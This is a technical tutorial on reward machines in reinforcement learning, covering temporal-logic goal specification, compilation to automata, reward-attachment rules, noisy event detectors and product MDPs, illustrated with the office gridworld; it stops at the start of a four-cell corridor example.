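# Reward machines and product MDPs: encoding temporal goals as rewards, and what happens to reward after the goal is reached

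## Goals that depend on history, and the machine that tracks them

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The machine reads events from the agent's environment, moves between a few internal states in response, and gives reward according to the state it is in. Designers use it for goals that require some events to happen in a certain order and others never to happen along the way. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the device, and *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gave it a cleaner definition with explicit terminal states.

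Their running example is the office gridworld, a small floor plan where the agent moves one square at a time north, south, east or west. It picks up coffee by stepping on a coffee square, picks up mail by stepping on the mail square, and delivers whatever it carries by stepping on the office square. Some squares hold decorations, which break if the agent steps on them. The task is to deliver coffee to the office without breaking a decoration.

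A reward that depends only on the agent's position cannot express this task. If entering the office square gives a reward of 1, an agent that walks straight there without coffee collects it, and a detour to the coffee square only takes extra time. If entering the office gives 0, the delivery brings no reward. Rewarding the coffee square as well doesn't fix this, because the agent can then collect reward by stepping on and off that square without ever going near the office. Basing the reward on the last move instead of the last position doesn't help either, because the final step into the office is the same with or without coffee.

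The agent's choice of action must also depend on history. In a corridor with the office at the left end and the coffee at the right end, an agent that starts in the middle should go right to get the coffee, then keep going left when it returns to the middle square. A rule that assigns one action to each square cannot do both.

A reward like this is called non-Markovian because it depends on earlier history, not just on the current transition. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove give the example of a robot that should earn reward for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019), Gaon and Brafman explain that an agent that ignores this history may learn to never make coffee or to always make it, regardless of what the user wants, depending on how often people ask for it and how much effort it takes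 to make.

The remedy is to add memory to the state, and often very little is needed. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a process with two states, in only one of which a condition p is true, and an agent that is rewarded only the first time p becomes true. One extra bit, recording whether p has already been true, is enough. The two states become four, one of which carries the reward, and the reward then depends only on the current enlarged state. Similarly, including a "carrying coffee" flag in the state of an office gridworld would have avoided much of the problem. But finding the right extra variables by hand takes some ingenuity, as Bacchus and colleagues noted, and more if the enlarged state space is to stay small. A reward machine is a systematic way to specify this memory.

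### Decision processes, returns and Q-learning

The standard underlying model is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $\langle S, A, r, p, \gamma \rangle$. Here $S$ is a finite set of states and $A$ is a finite set of actions. The probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ is $p(s'|s,a)$, and the reward for that transition is $r(s,a,s')$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is greater than 0 and at most 1. Some states may be terminal, meaning the episode ends when the agent reaches one. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$.

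The agent tries to maximise its expected return, where the return from time $t$ is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead adds about 0.35 to the return, and one twenty steps ahead adds about 0.12. Discounting therefore favours short routes even though the reward has no term for speed. With $\gamma = 1$, a late delivery is worth as much as an early one.

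The Q-function $q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The Q-function of an optimal policy satisfies the Bellman optimality equation,

$$q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\left( r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} q^*(s',a') \right),$$

and an agent that knows $q^*$ acts optimally by picking the action with the highest value. Q-learning estimates $q^*$ from experience, without knowing $p$ or $r$ in advance. After each step from $s$ to $s'$ it moves its current estimate $\tilde q(s,a)$ a fraction $\alpha$ (the learning rate) of the way towards a target:

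$$\tilde q(s,a) \leftarrow \tilde q(s,a) + \alpha \left( r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde q(s',a') - \tilde q(s,a) \right).$$

The target contains the learner's own estimate for the next state, a practice known as bootstrapping. If $s'$ is terminal, however, the target is just $r(s,a,s')$.

In code the exception is a single branch, but it makes a large difference to the target. Suppose the step into the office gives a reward of 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If that step ends the episode, its target is 1. If the episode continues and the learner's estimated value for the best action from the office is 4, the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$. The step's reward is the same in both cases, but the target includes the estimated value of what follows only if the episode continues.

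Tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if the learner keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely. This guarantee assumes a Markovian reward. In a version of the office where the episode ends at the first visit to the office square, a learner that sees only its position gets a target of 1 on some visits and 0 on others, so its estimate hovers around the fraction of visits on which it was carrying coffee. That fraction depends on the agent's past behaviour as much as on the task. I expect the same kind of averaging causes the never-or-always behaviour that Gaon and Brafman describe.

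### Events, labels and automata

To track the coffee, the machine needs a signal when something relevant happens. The designer first fixes a finite set $\mathcal{P}$ of events. For the office these are coffee ($c$), mail ($m$), office ($o$), decoration ($d$) and four marked locations, A to D. A labelling function $L: S \times A \times S \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}$ then maps each environment transition to the set of events that are true of it. A step onto the office square gets the label $\{o\}$, and a step onto an unmarked square gets the empty label $\varnothing$. A run of the agent therefore produces a sequence of labels, called a trace.

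*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) points out that without a suitable labelling function, a reward machine cannot represent even some Markovian tasks, and proposes a variant that does not need one. The basic theory also assumes that the labels are correct, but real detectors make mistakes. In the office example, if a sensor reported coffee when there was none, the machine would reward the agent for arriving empty-handed. *Reward Machines for Deep RL* (2024) studies learning when the agent is uncertain which events have occurred.

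A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is the simplest machine that can read a trace. It consists of a finite set of states, an alphabet of input symbols (here, the possible labels), a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol, an initial state, and a set of accepting states. It accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends. Four states are enough for the coffee task: no coffee yet, coffee in hand, delivered, and decoration broken. Only "delivered" is accepting. The DFA accepts the trace $\varnothing, \{c\}, \varnothing, \{o\}$, which takes it to "delivered", but rejects $\{o\}, \varnothing, \{c\}$, which contains the same events in the wrong order and takes it to "coffee in hand".

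### Saying what the goal is

Drawing an automaton by hand is easy enough for the coffee example but tedious for longer goals, so researchers often write the goal as a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL adds a few operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) gives the usual meaning of LTL formulas on infinite traces. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) examines the finite-trace version, LTLf, which has the same syntax.

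| Operator | Symbol | On an infinite trace | On a finite trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next | $\bigcirc\varphi$, or X | $\varphi$ holds at the following instant | The same, but false at the last instant, which has no successor |
| Eventually | $\Diamond\varphi$, or F | $\varphi$ holds now or at some later instant | $\varphi$ holds at some instant from now to the last |
| Always | $\Box\varphi$, or G | $\varphi$ holds now and at every later instant | $\varphi$ holds at every instant from now to the last |
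| Until | $\varphi\,\mathcal{U}\,\psi$ | $\psi$ holds now or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every instant before that | The same, with $\psi$ true no later than the last instant |

Two of these are shorthand: $\Diamond\varphi$ is $\mathit{true}\,\mathcal{U}\,\varphi$, and $\Box\varphi$ is $\neg\Diamond\neg\varphi$.

Each operator means nearly the same thing on finite and infinite traces, but combinations of operators can differ greatly in meaning. On an infinite trace, $\Box\Diamond o$ requires the agent to visit the office infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace it requires only that the agent be at the office at the last instant, because there is no later instant in which to visit again. The formula $\Diamond\Box o$, which on an infinite trace requires the agent to reach the office and stay for good, reduces to the same condition on a finite trace. On finite traces,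 $\Box\Diamond o$ therefore does not express the goal that a robot keep coming back.

The coffee task needs only "until":

$$\neg d\;\,\mathcal{U}\;\,\bigl(c \wedge (\neg d\;\,\mathcal{U}\;\,o)\bigr).$$

The agent avoids decorations until it reaches the coffee, and from there avoids decorations until it reaches the office. (Each square carries at most one mark, so the formula need not deal with a decoration on the coffee square.)

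Success at this goal occurs after finitely many steps and cannot be undone, which matters a great deal for rewards. Kupferman and Vardi define a good prefix as a finite trace whose infinite continuations all satisfy the goal, and a bad prefix as one whose infinite continuations all violate it. A goal is co-safe if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix, and safe if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. Coffee delivery is co-safe. "Never break a decoration", $\Box\neg d$, is safe because breaking one decoration violates it permanently, though no finite number of steps without a breakage guarantees that the goal will be satisfied. Negation swaps the two classes, so $\Diamond d$, the negation of $\Box\neg d$, is co-safe.

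Many goals belong to neither class. One is $\Box\Diamond o$, since any finite history leaves both outcomes open. A less obvious one is $\Diamond(c \wedge \Diamond o) \wedge \Box\neg d$. Both this formula and the coffee task's fit the English phrase "deliver coffee without breaking a decoration", and they differ only in that this one still forbids breaking a decoration after the delivery. A delivery therefore doesn't give a good prefix, because the agent could still break a decoration later. An agent that never breaks a decoration and never delivers coffee violates the goal, but its history has no bad prefix.

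Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula is safe or co-safe is hard (PSPACE-complete), but *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) gives a shortcut based on the formula's form. Once all negations have been pushed inwards until they apply only to single events, a formula with no "until" is safe, and one with no "release", the dual of "until", is co-safe. The coffee formula passes the second test, so it is co-safe. Every co-safe formula has a DFA that accepts its good prefixes (*To Explore or Not to Explore*, 2022), so finite memory is enough to detect when the formula has been satisfied.

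### The reward machine itself

A DFA delivers a verdict on a history, and a learner needs numbers. Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine, for given events $\mathcal{P}$, environment states $S$ and actions $A$, as a tuple $\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$:

- $U$ is a finite set of machine states, and $u_0 \in U$ is the initial one.
- $F$ is a finite set of terminal states, with no member in common with $U$.
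- $\delta_u: U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U \cup F$ is the transition function, which takes the current machine state and the current label to the next machine state.
- $\delta_r$ gives each machine state its own reward function over environment transitions. While the machine is in $u$, taking action $a$ in $s$ and arriving in $s'$ earns the number $\delta_r(u)(s,a,s')$.

The last item allows, for example, a machine that rewards speed in one phase of a task and energy savings in another. Most examples need only a simple reward machine, a special case in which $\delta_r: U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R}$ returns a number that depends only on the machine state and the label, so each transition in the diagram has one number.

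In a DFA, $F$ conventionally stands for the accepting states, which mark success, but in a reward machine it stands for the terminal states, which end the episode whether the agent has succeeded or failed. A reward machine for a task that never ends has an empty $F$.

A reward machine needs only one state to express any Markovian reward, because there is no history to remember. With more states, the reward can depend on any feature of the history that a regular expression can describe, including sequences, loops, conditions and prohibitions. A reward machine can't count without limit, so it can't base the reward on the total number of times the agent has visited a square. The reward values are also fixed, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) replaces them with probability distributions to handle noisy rewards.

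The coffee machine is a simple reward machine with two ordinary states, $u_0$ (no coffee yet) and $u_1$ (coffee in hand), plus terminal states.

| Machine state | Condition on the label | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | no coffee, no decoration | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | coffee, no decoration | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | decoration | terminal | 0 |
| $u_1$ | no office, no decoration | $u_1$ | 0 |
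| $u_1$ | office, no decoration | terminal | 1 |
| $u_1$ | decoration | terminal | 0 |

Consider a run with the labels $\varnothing, \{c\}, \varnothing, \varnothing, \{o\}$. The machine stays in $u_0$ on the first step and moves to $u_1$ on the second, when the agent reaches the coffee. It stays in $u_1$ for the next two steps, as the agent crosses empty floor. The reward is 0 on each of these four steps. On the fifth step the agent enters the office, the machine outputs a reward of 1 and moves to a terminal state, and the episode ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return from the start is $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. A route four steps longer would have a return of about 0.43.

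Now take the labels $\{o\}, \varnothing, \{c\}, \varnothing, \{d\}$. The agent enters the office on its first step, but an office label has no effect in $u_0$, so the machine stays there and gives a reward of 0. Entering the same square would give a reward of 1 in $u_1$, a difference that a reward based only on position could not express. On the third step, the agent picks up coffee and the machine moves to $u_1$. On the fifth, the agent steps on a decoration, the machine moves to a terminal state, and the episode ends with a return of 0.

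Breaking the decoration brings no direct penalty, but the agent forfeits the reward of 1 that it could still have earned. This is enough to deter it as long as a delivery remains possible. Designers who want a stronger deterrent can put a penalty on that transition. Alechina and Logan use a reward of minus infinity in *Lecture 2*.

To use any of this, the agent needs a policy that takes both its position and the machine state as input. The reward is Markovian again over these pairs.

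The terminal state also means that the agent receives no reward after a delivery, which was a design choice. The 2018 definition had no terminal states, and the reward machine that Toro Icarte and colleagues drew for the coffee task moved, after a delivery, to a state it never left, where every reward was 0. In the same paper, a reward machine for patrolling A, B, C and D gives a reward of 1 at the end of each round and returns to its initial state, so the agent can receive the reward again. The coffee formula doesn't determine whether reward should stop, continue or start again after a delivery, because a good prefix satisfies it whatever happens next.

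## Turning a temporal goal into a reward machine

A designer can draw a reward machine by hand, as Toro Icarte and colleagues did for the coffee task, or write the goal as a formula and use software to build most of the machine.

1. Choose the events, and write the labelling function that detects them.
2. Write the goal as a temporal formula or a regular expression over those events.
3. Compile it to a DFA.
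4. Attach rewards to the DFA's transitions, which makes it a reward machine.
5. Run the machine on sample traces and check that the rewards are the intended ones.

Only the third step is fully automatic. The fourth requires choosing between rules that differ in what happens after the agent reaches the goal.

*LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) gives the general construction. It proposes reward machines as a common format for many specification languages, so that researchers don't need a new learning algorithm for each one. The method accepts any language whose formulas compile to DFAs, including LTLf, regular expressions, and past-time temporal logic, whose operators refer to earlier steps instead of later ones. It doesn't cover goals such as $\Box\Diamond o$ on infinite traces, because they need automata that read infinite words.

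Backward-looking operators suit rewards because the reward at a given step can depend only on what has already happened. With them, the coffee goal is met at the current step if the agent is at the office, had coffee at an earlier step, and has never stepped on a decoration.

### The construction

The input is a set of pairs $\{(r_1 : \varphi_1), \dots, (r_n : \varphi_n)\}$, each with a number $r_k$ and a formula $\varphi_k$. After every step, the labels so far count as a finished trace, and the agent receives $r_k$ for each formula that this trace satisfies. For a history $\tau$, the reward is therefore

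$$R(\tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k \cdot \mathbf{1}(\tau \models \varphi_k),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

To build the machine, first compile each $\varphi_k$ to a DFA with states $Q^{(k)}$, transition function $\delta^{(k)}$ and accepting states $F^{(k)}$. Then run all the DFAs side by side. A state of the machine is a tuple $q = (q^{(1)}, \dots, q^{(n)})$ with one entry per DFA, and the initial state is the tuple of their initial states. A label $\sigma$ moves every entry at once:

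$$\delta(q,\sigma) = \bigl(\delta^{(1)}(q^{(1)},\sigma), \dots, \delta^{(n)}(q^{(n)},\sigma)\bigr).$$

The reward for that transition is

$$\rho(q,\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k \cdot \mathbf{1}\bigl(\delta^{(k)}(q^{(k)},\sigma) \in F^{(k)}\bigr).$$

The $k$-th DFA contributes $r_k$ on every transition that ends in one of its accepting states, including a transition from an accepting state to itself.

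Camacho and colleagues prove that this machine gives exactly the specified reward after every history. The $k$-th DFA accepts exactly the traces that satisfy $\varphi_k$, so after the latest label its entry is in $F^{(k)}$ if and only if the history satisfies $\varphi_k$. The machine's reward and the specified reward are therefore sums of the same terms.

Suppose a first coffee delivery earns a reward of 1 and a first mail delivery earns 0.5, and ignore decorations. Each formula needs a DFA with four states: nothing yet, item in hand, delivered on this step, and delivered earlier. Only "delivered on this step" is accepting. An agent that enters the office with both items moves both DFAs into their accepting states and gets 1.5. On the next step both move to "delivered earlier", and the reward is 0 from then on.

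If the $k$-th DFA has $m_k$ states, the machine needs at most $m_1 \times \dots \times m_n$ states. It has at most $2^n$ different rewards, one for each set of formulas that could hold at the same time. In the example, the limits are 16 states and four rewards (0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5). If each square carries at most one mark, only 14 of the 16 states are reachable, because an agent that delivers one item while holding the other delivers both. For each item, the states "delivered on this step" and "delivered earlier" can also be merged, because the machine gives rewards on transitions and neither state leads to any more reward. That leaves three states per item and nine in total, but ten items would still need $3^{10}$, or 59,049, states.

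The DFAs can also be large. Compilers usually first turn an LTLf formula into a nondeterministic automaton, in which one label may allow several next states. They then convert it to a DFA whose states are sets of the earlier automaton's states. Each conversion can cause exponential growth, so in the worst case the DFA's size is double-exponential in the length of the formula. As Alechina and Logan point out, this growth also increases the number of values the learner has to learn, because it needs one for every combination of environment state and machine state.

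The worst case seems to matter little for the small goals in this literature. Camacho and colleagues, who use Spot for LTL, report that the available tools work well in practice. Alechina and Logan also list Lydia, Lisa 2, Owl and LTLf2DFA, which has an online interface.

### Two rules for attaching the reward

The construction gives reward at every accepting step, so the details of the formula determine when the reward ends. The accepting state of the "until" formula for coffee is a sink. With a reward of 1, the agent therefore gets 1 for the delivery and 1 on every later step, which can add up to far more than the delivery is worth.

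Camacho and colleagues avoid this in their coffee example by adding a clause to the formula. The clause requires that, once the agent has had coffee, it is at the office at the last instant of the trace and not earlier. When the agent delivers the coffee, its visit to the office is at the last instant so far, so the formula is true. One step later, that visit is no longer at the last instant, so the formula becomes false and stays false.

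Alechina and Logan teach a simpler rule, in which a "task completion" machine gives a nonzero reward only on a transition into a terminal state. The reward is positive (for example, 1) if that state is accepting and negative (for example, minus infinity) otherwise. The episode ends at the delivery, so the formula needs no extra clause.

The table shows the rewards for an agent that fetches coffee, delivers it, takes one more step and then breaks a decoration.

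| Machine | $\varnothing$ | $\{c\}$ | $\{o\}$ | $\varnothing$ | $\{d\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Until" formula, reward at every accepting step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\Diamond(c \wedge \Diamond o) \wedge \Box\neg d$, reward at every accepting step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same with the "last instant" clause | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Task completion machine | 0 | 0 | 1 | episode over | |

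A designer who tests only on traces that end at the delivery can't tell these machines apart, so some of the sample traces should continue past the first success.

Labels that contain two events are also useful tests. On the label $\{c, o\}$, the hand-drawn coffee machine moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$ and gives a reward of 0. A machine compiled from the "until" formula treats the same label as a completed delivery, because the formula allows the agent to reach the office at the same instant as it gets the coffee. No square in the grid has both marks, so the difference matters only if a faulty detector reports both.

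Alechina and Logan state that any optimal policy for a task completion machine satisfies the LTLf formula, provided that the agent can satisfy it. This result relies heavily on the infinite penalty, which causes a problem in an environment with chance. If every route to the office carries even a tiny risk of breaking a decoration, every attempt has an expected return of minus infinity, so an agent that can safely stand still does better by never fetching the coffee. A large finite penalty avoids this, but then the agent may accept some risk of a breakage.

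The rule also fits only goals that are completed at a particular moment. On finite traces, an agent satisfies $\Box\neg d$ from its first step, as long as $d$ is false at that step. A machine that ended the episode at the first accepting state would reward the agent for avoiding $d$ for only one step.

### Machines from plans, traces and language models

Writing the formula or the machine by hand is still hard for larger tasks. In *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) describe it as error-prone, and point in particular to the error of requiring an order that the task doesn't need. If a machine requires wood before iron, an agent that passes the iron first has to come back for it. The agent may then learn the best policy for the machine and still do the task badly.

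Their alternative starts from a planning domain, a list of high-level actions with the conditions each one requires and the changes it makes. In their Minecraft-like grid world, for example, using the factory requires wood and iron, consumes both and produces a bridge. Using the toolshed turns wood and grass into a rope bridge. A planner finds the ways to reach the goal, and the reward machine tracks the agent's progress along them.

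Illanes and colleagues earlier built the machine from a single plan. Varricchione and colleagues build it from every partial-order plan, which fixes the order of two actions only where it matters. Their machine gives −1 on each transition until the agent reaches the goal, so a shorter route has a higher return. They prove that, from every starting state, the best policy under this machine is at least as good as the best policy under a machine built from any single plan.

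In one test, agents could complete the task by collecting either gold or a gem. The agent whose reward machine contained all the plans chose the gem and took 60 steps, the same number as an agent whose machine contained only the gem plan. An agent whose machine allowed only gold by way of a rope bridge took 63 steps. A fourth agent, whose machine allowed only gold by way of an iron bridge, still couldn't complete the task after 10 million training steps.

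The extra freedom slowed learning in all three tasks tested, and the number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions. The guarantee also depends on the planning domain. For example, if the domain leaves out grass, the machine cannot reward the agent for building a rope bridge.

Other methods learn the machine from experience. Most keep a provisional machine while the agent explores. When a run contradicts it, for example because the agent succeeded but the machine is not in its accepting state, the method adds that trace to a list of examples and searches for a machine that fits them all. Many of these methods look for the smallest machine that fits, which can leave out a necessary step. Parac, Nodari and colleagues give an example in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), where the agent can only reach the office by way of the coffee.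 A machine that requires only the office event fits every trace the environment can produce, so the learner omits the coffee.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer a reward machine from the behaviour of an expert that already does the task, without using rewards or labels. If the expert acts differently in the same square after two different histories, the machine must have been in two different states. Each such pair of histories gives a constraint, and a solver searches for a labelling function and a set of transitions that satisfy all the constraints.

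They tested this on 4-by-4 grids, with an active version that picks the most informative pairs to ask about. On a pick-up and drop-off task, the active version's better setting recovered the true labels and transitions, up to renaming, in all 15 trials with histories of up to 12 steps. On a patrol of four rooms, it recovered them in 96.6% of 30 trials with histories of up to 13 steps. The exhaustive version needed 414 million pairs for histories of only nine steps, while the active one used about 292,000.

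Shehab and colleagues describe the method as a foundational step, not yet a practical solution, partly because it assumes access to the expert's exact action probabilities after any history. The method also needs a separate procedure to determine the rewards, and different reward machines can make the same behaviour optimal.

Language models can write reward machines from a description in plain English. *ARM-FM* (2025) does this with foundation models (large pretrained models) and gives the learner a language embedding of each machine state so that it can reuse skills across similar tasks. These machines give small rewards for intermediate steps, such as collecting a key or opening a door. The agent may be able to collect such a reward twice, depending on the transitions the model wrote, which is another reason to test on long traces.

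*RM-VLM* (2026) also automates the detection of events. A language model proposes one set of events for a whole family of tasks. For each task, it then writes small machines for the subtasks and combines them into one. A vision-language model marks the time steps in recorded episodes at which each event occurs. Its answers can be wrong, so *RM-VLM* treats it as a noisy labelling function.

### When a detector is wrong

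Labelling errors are probably the main reason a correct machine fails in practice. The coffee machine has no transition from $u_1$ back to $u_0$, because in the intended task the agent never loses the coffee. A single false report of coffee therefore keeps the machine in $u_1$ for the rest of the episode, where the agent can collect the reward without having the coffee.

Small error rates add up over many steps. If the detector wrongly reports coffee on 1% of steps, the chance that the machine has moved to $u_1$ after 100 steps without any coffee is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Missing a real coffee does less damage, since the agent can step on the square again. Falsely detecting a decoration is worse, because it ends the episode.

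Rare events make this harder because even an accurate detector can produce many false reports. Parac and colleagues give the example of an office with 108 squares, two of which have coffee, and a detector that is right 99% of the time whether or not coffee is present. Over 10,800 visits spread evenly across the squares, the agent would be on a coffee square 200 times, and the detector would fire on 198 of those visits. It would also fire on 106 of the 10,600 visits to other squares, so a report of coffee would be correct only about 65% of the time.

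Their method, Prob-IRM, keeps a probability for each machine state instead of choosing one. In this example, after a single report of coffee, it assigns about 0.65 to $u_1$ and 0.35 to $u_0$. The policy takes these probabilities and the agent's observation of its environment as input. The reward at each step is the increase in the probability of the accepting state minus the increase in the probability of the rejecting one. Prob-IRM also learns the machine itself from noisy traces, and it can ignore a few traces if fitting them would make the machine too complicated.

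Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM with detectors whose reports were true 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a coffee detector in the 108-square office would need to be about 99.5% accurate for 80% of its reports to be true. In the main experiments, only the detectors for the first event or events of the task were noisy. Prob-IRM did as well as a correct hand-written machine on coffee delivery, and on coffee and mail delivery, at all three levels. On a tour of four locations, it did well at 100% and 90% but got worse at 80%. An earlier learning method that treats every label as correct did well on these tasks without noise and much worse with it.

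When all the detectors for the coffee task were noisy, Prob-IRM outperformed the hand-written machine. Prob-IRM ends an episode once the terminal states have a combined probability of at least one half. With the hand-written machine, a little probability shifted towards the accepting state at every step, which could end an episode before the agent had delivered anything. This shift happened to be slower with the learned machine.

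With detectors at 80%, performance was high for sequences of up to three locations, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. The learner needs some successful runs without labelling errors to find the right machine, and the chance of seeing such a run shrinks exponentially with the length of the task.

Prob-IRM also wrongly treats every reading as new evidence, even if the agent hasn't moved. In one example, an agent on a coffee square pushes against a wall, and two more identical readings raise the probability of $u_1$ from 0.65 to 0.96. Since reward depends on these probabilities, an agent could in principle gain extra reward by staying where a detector tends to be wrong in its favour. Parac and colleagues saw little practical effect in their experiments.

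A more important limitation is that Prob-IRM assumes a reliable source, such as a human supervisor, indicates during training when an episode has ended and whether the agent succeeded. The method can therefore handle uncertainty about progress towards the goal, but its training still depends on knowing whether the agent has reached it.

### Machines that read the state directly

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* proposes machines whose transitions have guards, which are formulas about the environment's own variables, instead of conditions on labels. For example, the guard $2 \le x < 3 \land 5 \le y < 6$ might replace the event "office". Guards on transitions from one machine state to different next states must never be true together, and each state's guards must together cover every possible input, so that the machine always has exactly one next state.

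The paper's learning algorithm, LSRM, begins with a one-state machine and compares its rewards with those from the environment. After a mismatch, it stores the run and uses a constraint solver to find a machine with as few states as possible that reproduces the rewards in every stored run. The user can supply either the possible guards or only a template, such as "each variable lies in some interval", for which the solver finds the numbers.

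LSRM learned optimal policies with both kinds of guard in a grid version of the office, and good but not optimal policies in continuous environments. An ordinary deep Q-network did worse than the machine-based methods, even though its input included the last 100 states.

With symbolic guards, the designer doesn't have to write event detectors, but the guards can still be wrong. In the continuous office, one learned guard began about 0.00005 units before the true edge of a room, so the machine would give a reward slightly too early. Intervals also work much better for coordinates than for camera images, because no simple range of pixel values identifies a cup of coffee.

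One learned machine differed from the true one in a more consequential way. The task was to visit two inner offices in order and return to the start, with rewards of 1, 2 and 10. After the reward of 10, the true machine moves to a new state that gives 0 forever. The learned machine had one state fewer and put the 10 on a self-loop, so it would give another 10 on every step the agent spent at the start if the environment kept running. No training run could have revealed the difference, because the episode ends as soon as the agent receives the 10.

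## Combining the machine with the environment

As the agent acts, the environment changes state according to its transition probabilities, and the reward machine changes state according to the labels. Toro Icarte and colleagues combine the environment and the machine into a single MDP, the product MDP, whose states are pairs $\langle s,u\rangle$ of an environment state and a machine state. Its reward depends only on the current transition, so Q-learning and other methods for ordinary MDPs work on it without modification.

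### States, transitions and rewards

The product MDP combines an environment that has states $S$, actions $A$, transition probabilities $p$ and discount factor $\gamma$ with a labelling function $L$ and a reward machine $\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r\rangle$. The product's states are $S \times (U \cup F)$, so every environment state appears once with each machine state, including the terminal states in $F$. The actions and discount factor stay the same. A run starts with the machine in $u_0$.

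Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in $\langle s,u\rangle$. The environment moves to $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$, as it would without the machine. The labelling function then gives the label $L(s,a,s')$, and the machine moves to $\delta_u(u, L(s,a,s'))$. Chance plays no part in this second move. A terminal machine state never changes, so let $\bar\delta(u,\sigma)$ stand for $\delta_u(u,\sigma)$ when $u$ is an ordinary machine state and for $u$ itself when $u$ is terminal. The transition rule is then

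$$p'(\langle s',u'\rangle \mid \langle s,u\rangle, a) = p(s'|s,a) \cdot \mathbf{1}\bigl(u' = \bar\delta(u, L(s,a,s'))\bigr),$$

where the last factor is 1 if $u'$ is the machine state that the label produces and 0 if it is any other.

For each $s'$, exactly one $u'$ gets the probability $p(s'|s,a)$ and all the others get 0, so the probabilities still sum to 1. The reward is

$$r'(\langle s,u\rangle, a, \langle s',u'\rangle) = \begin{cases} \delta_r(u)(s,a,s') & \text{if } u \in U,\\ 0 & \text{if } u \in F.\end{cases}$$

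In a simple reward machine, $\delta_r(u, L(s,a,s'))$ takes the place of $\delta_r(u)(s,a,s')$.

The rules for $u \in F$ make each terminal machine state a sink with zero reward. After a delivery, the agent in the product can keep walking around the office forever, but the machine state never changes and every reward is 0. The Q-learning algorithm that Toro Icarte and colleagues run on the product instead ends the episode at the delivery and uses the last reward alone as its target. Both treatments give the same values, because a state with no future reward has value 0, so the target $r + \gamma \cdot 0$ equals $r$.

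Other versions of the product don't have this property. *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models* (Abate, Almulla and colleagues, 2022) pairs the environment with a DFA and gives a reward of 1 on every transition into an accepting state, so an agent in an accepting sink keeps receiving 1 at every step.

### Why the returns are equal

Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy has the same expected return in the product as in the original environment with the machine attached. The proof is short. Fix a policy $\pi(a|s,u)$ and consider a run $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T$ that has not yet gone past a terminal machine state. In the original description, the probability of this run from $s_0$ is

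$$\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t|s_t,u_t)\, p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t), \qquad \text{where } u_{t+1} = \delta_u\bigl(u_t, L(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\bigr).$$

In the product, $p'$ replaces $p$, and a run also lists the machine states. If these are the states that the labels produce, every factor $p'$ equals the corresponding $p$, so the run has the same probability as in the environment. If any machine state is wrong, the factor for the first wrong state is 0, so the run has probability 0. Each run of the environment therefore matches exactly one possible run of the product, with the same probability.

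They also give the same reward at every step, since both use $\delta_r(u_t)(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. If the machine reaches a terminal state, the original episode ends, while the product continues with rewards of 0. Matching runs therefore have equal returns, and their average returns are equal too.

The proof works because the machine is deterministic. As Abate and colleagues point out, this also means that the product doesn't give the agent any new policies, because an agent that remembered its whole history could work out the machine state. The agent also loses nothing by remembering only the machine state. A finite MDP with $\gamma < 1$ always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so the best policy over pairs is as good as the best policy over complete histories.

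### A four-cell corridor

In this example, the environment is a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. The agent moves one cell left or right on each step, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It starts in cell 2 without coffee and picks up coffee on entering cell 1. The office is cell 4. There are no decorations, so the machine needs only $u_0$ (no coffee yet), $u_1$ (coffee in hand) and one terminal state. Delivering the coffee to the office gives a reward of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

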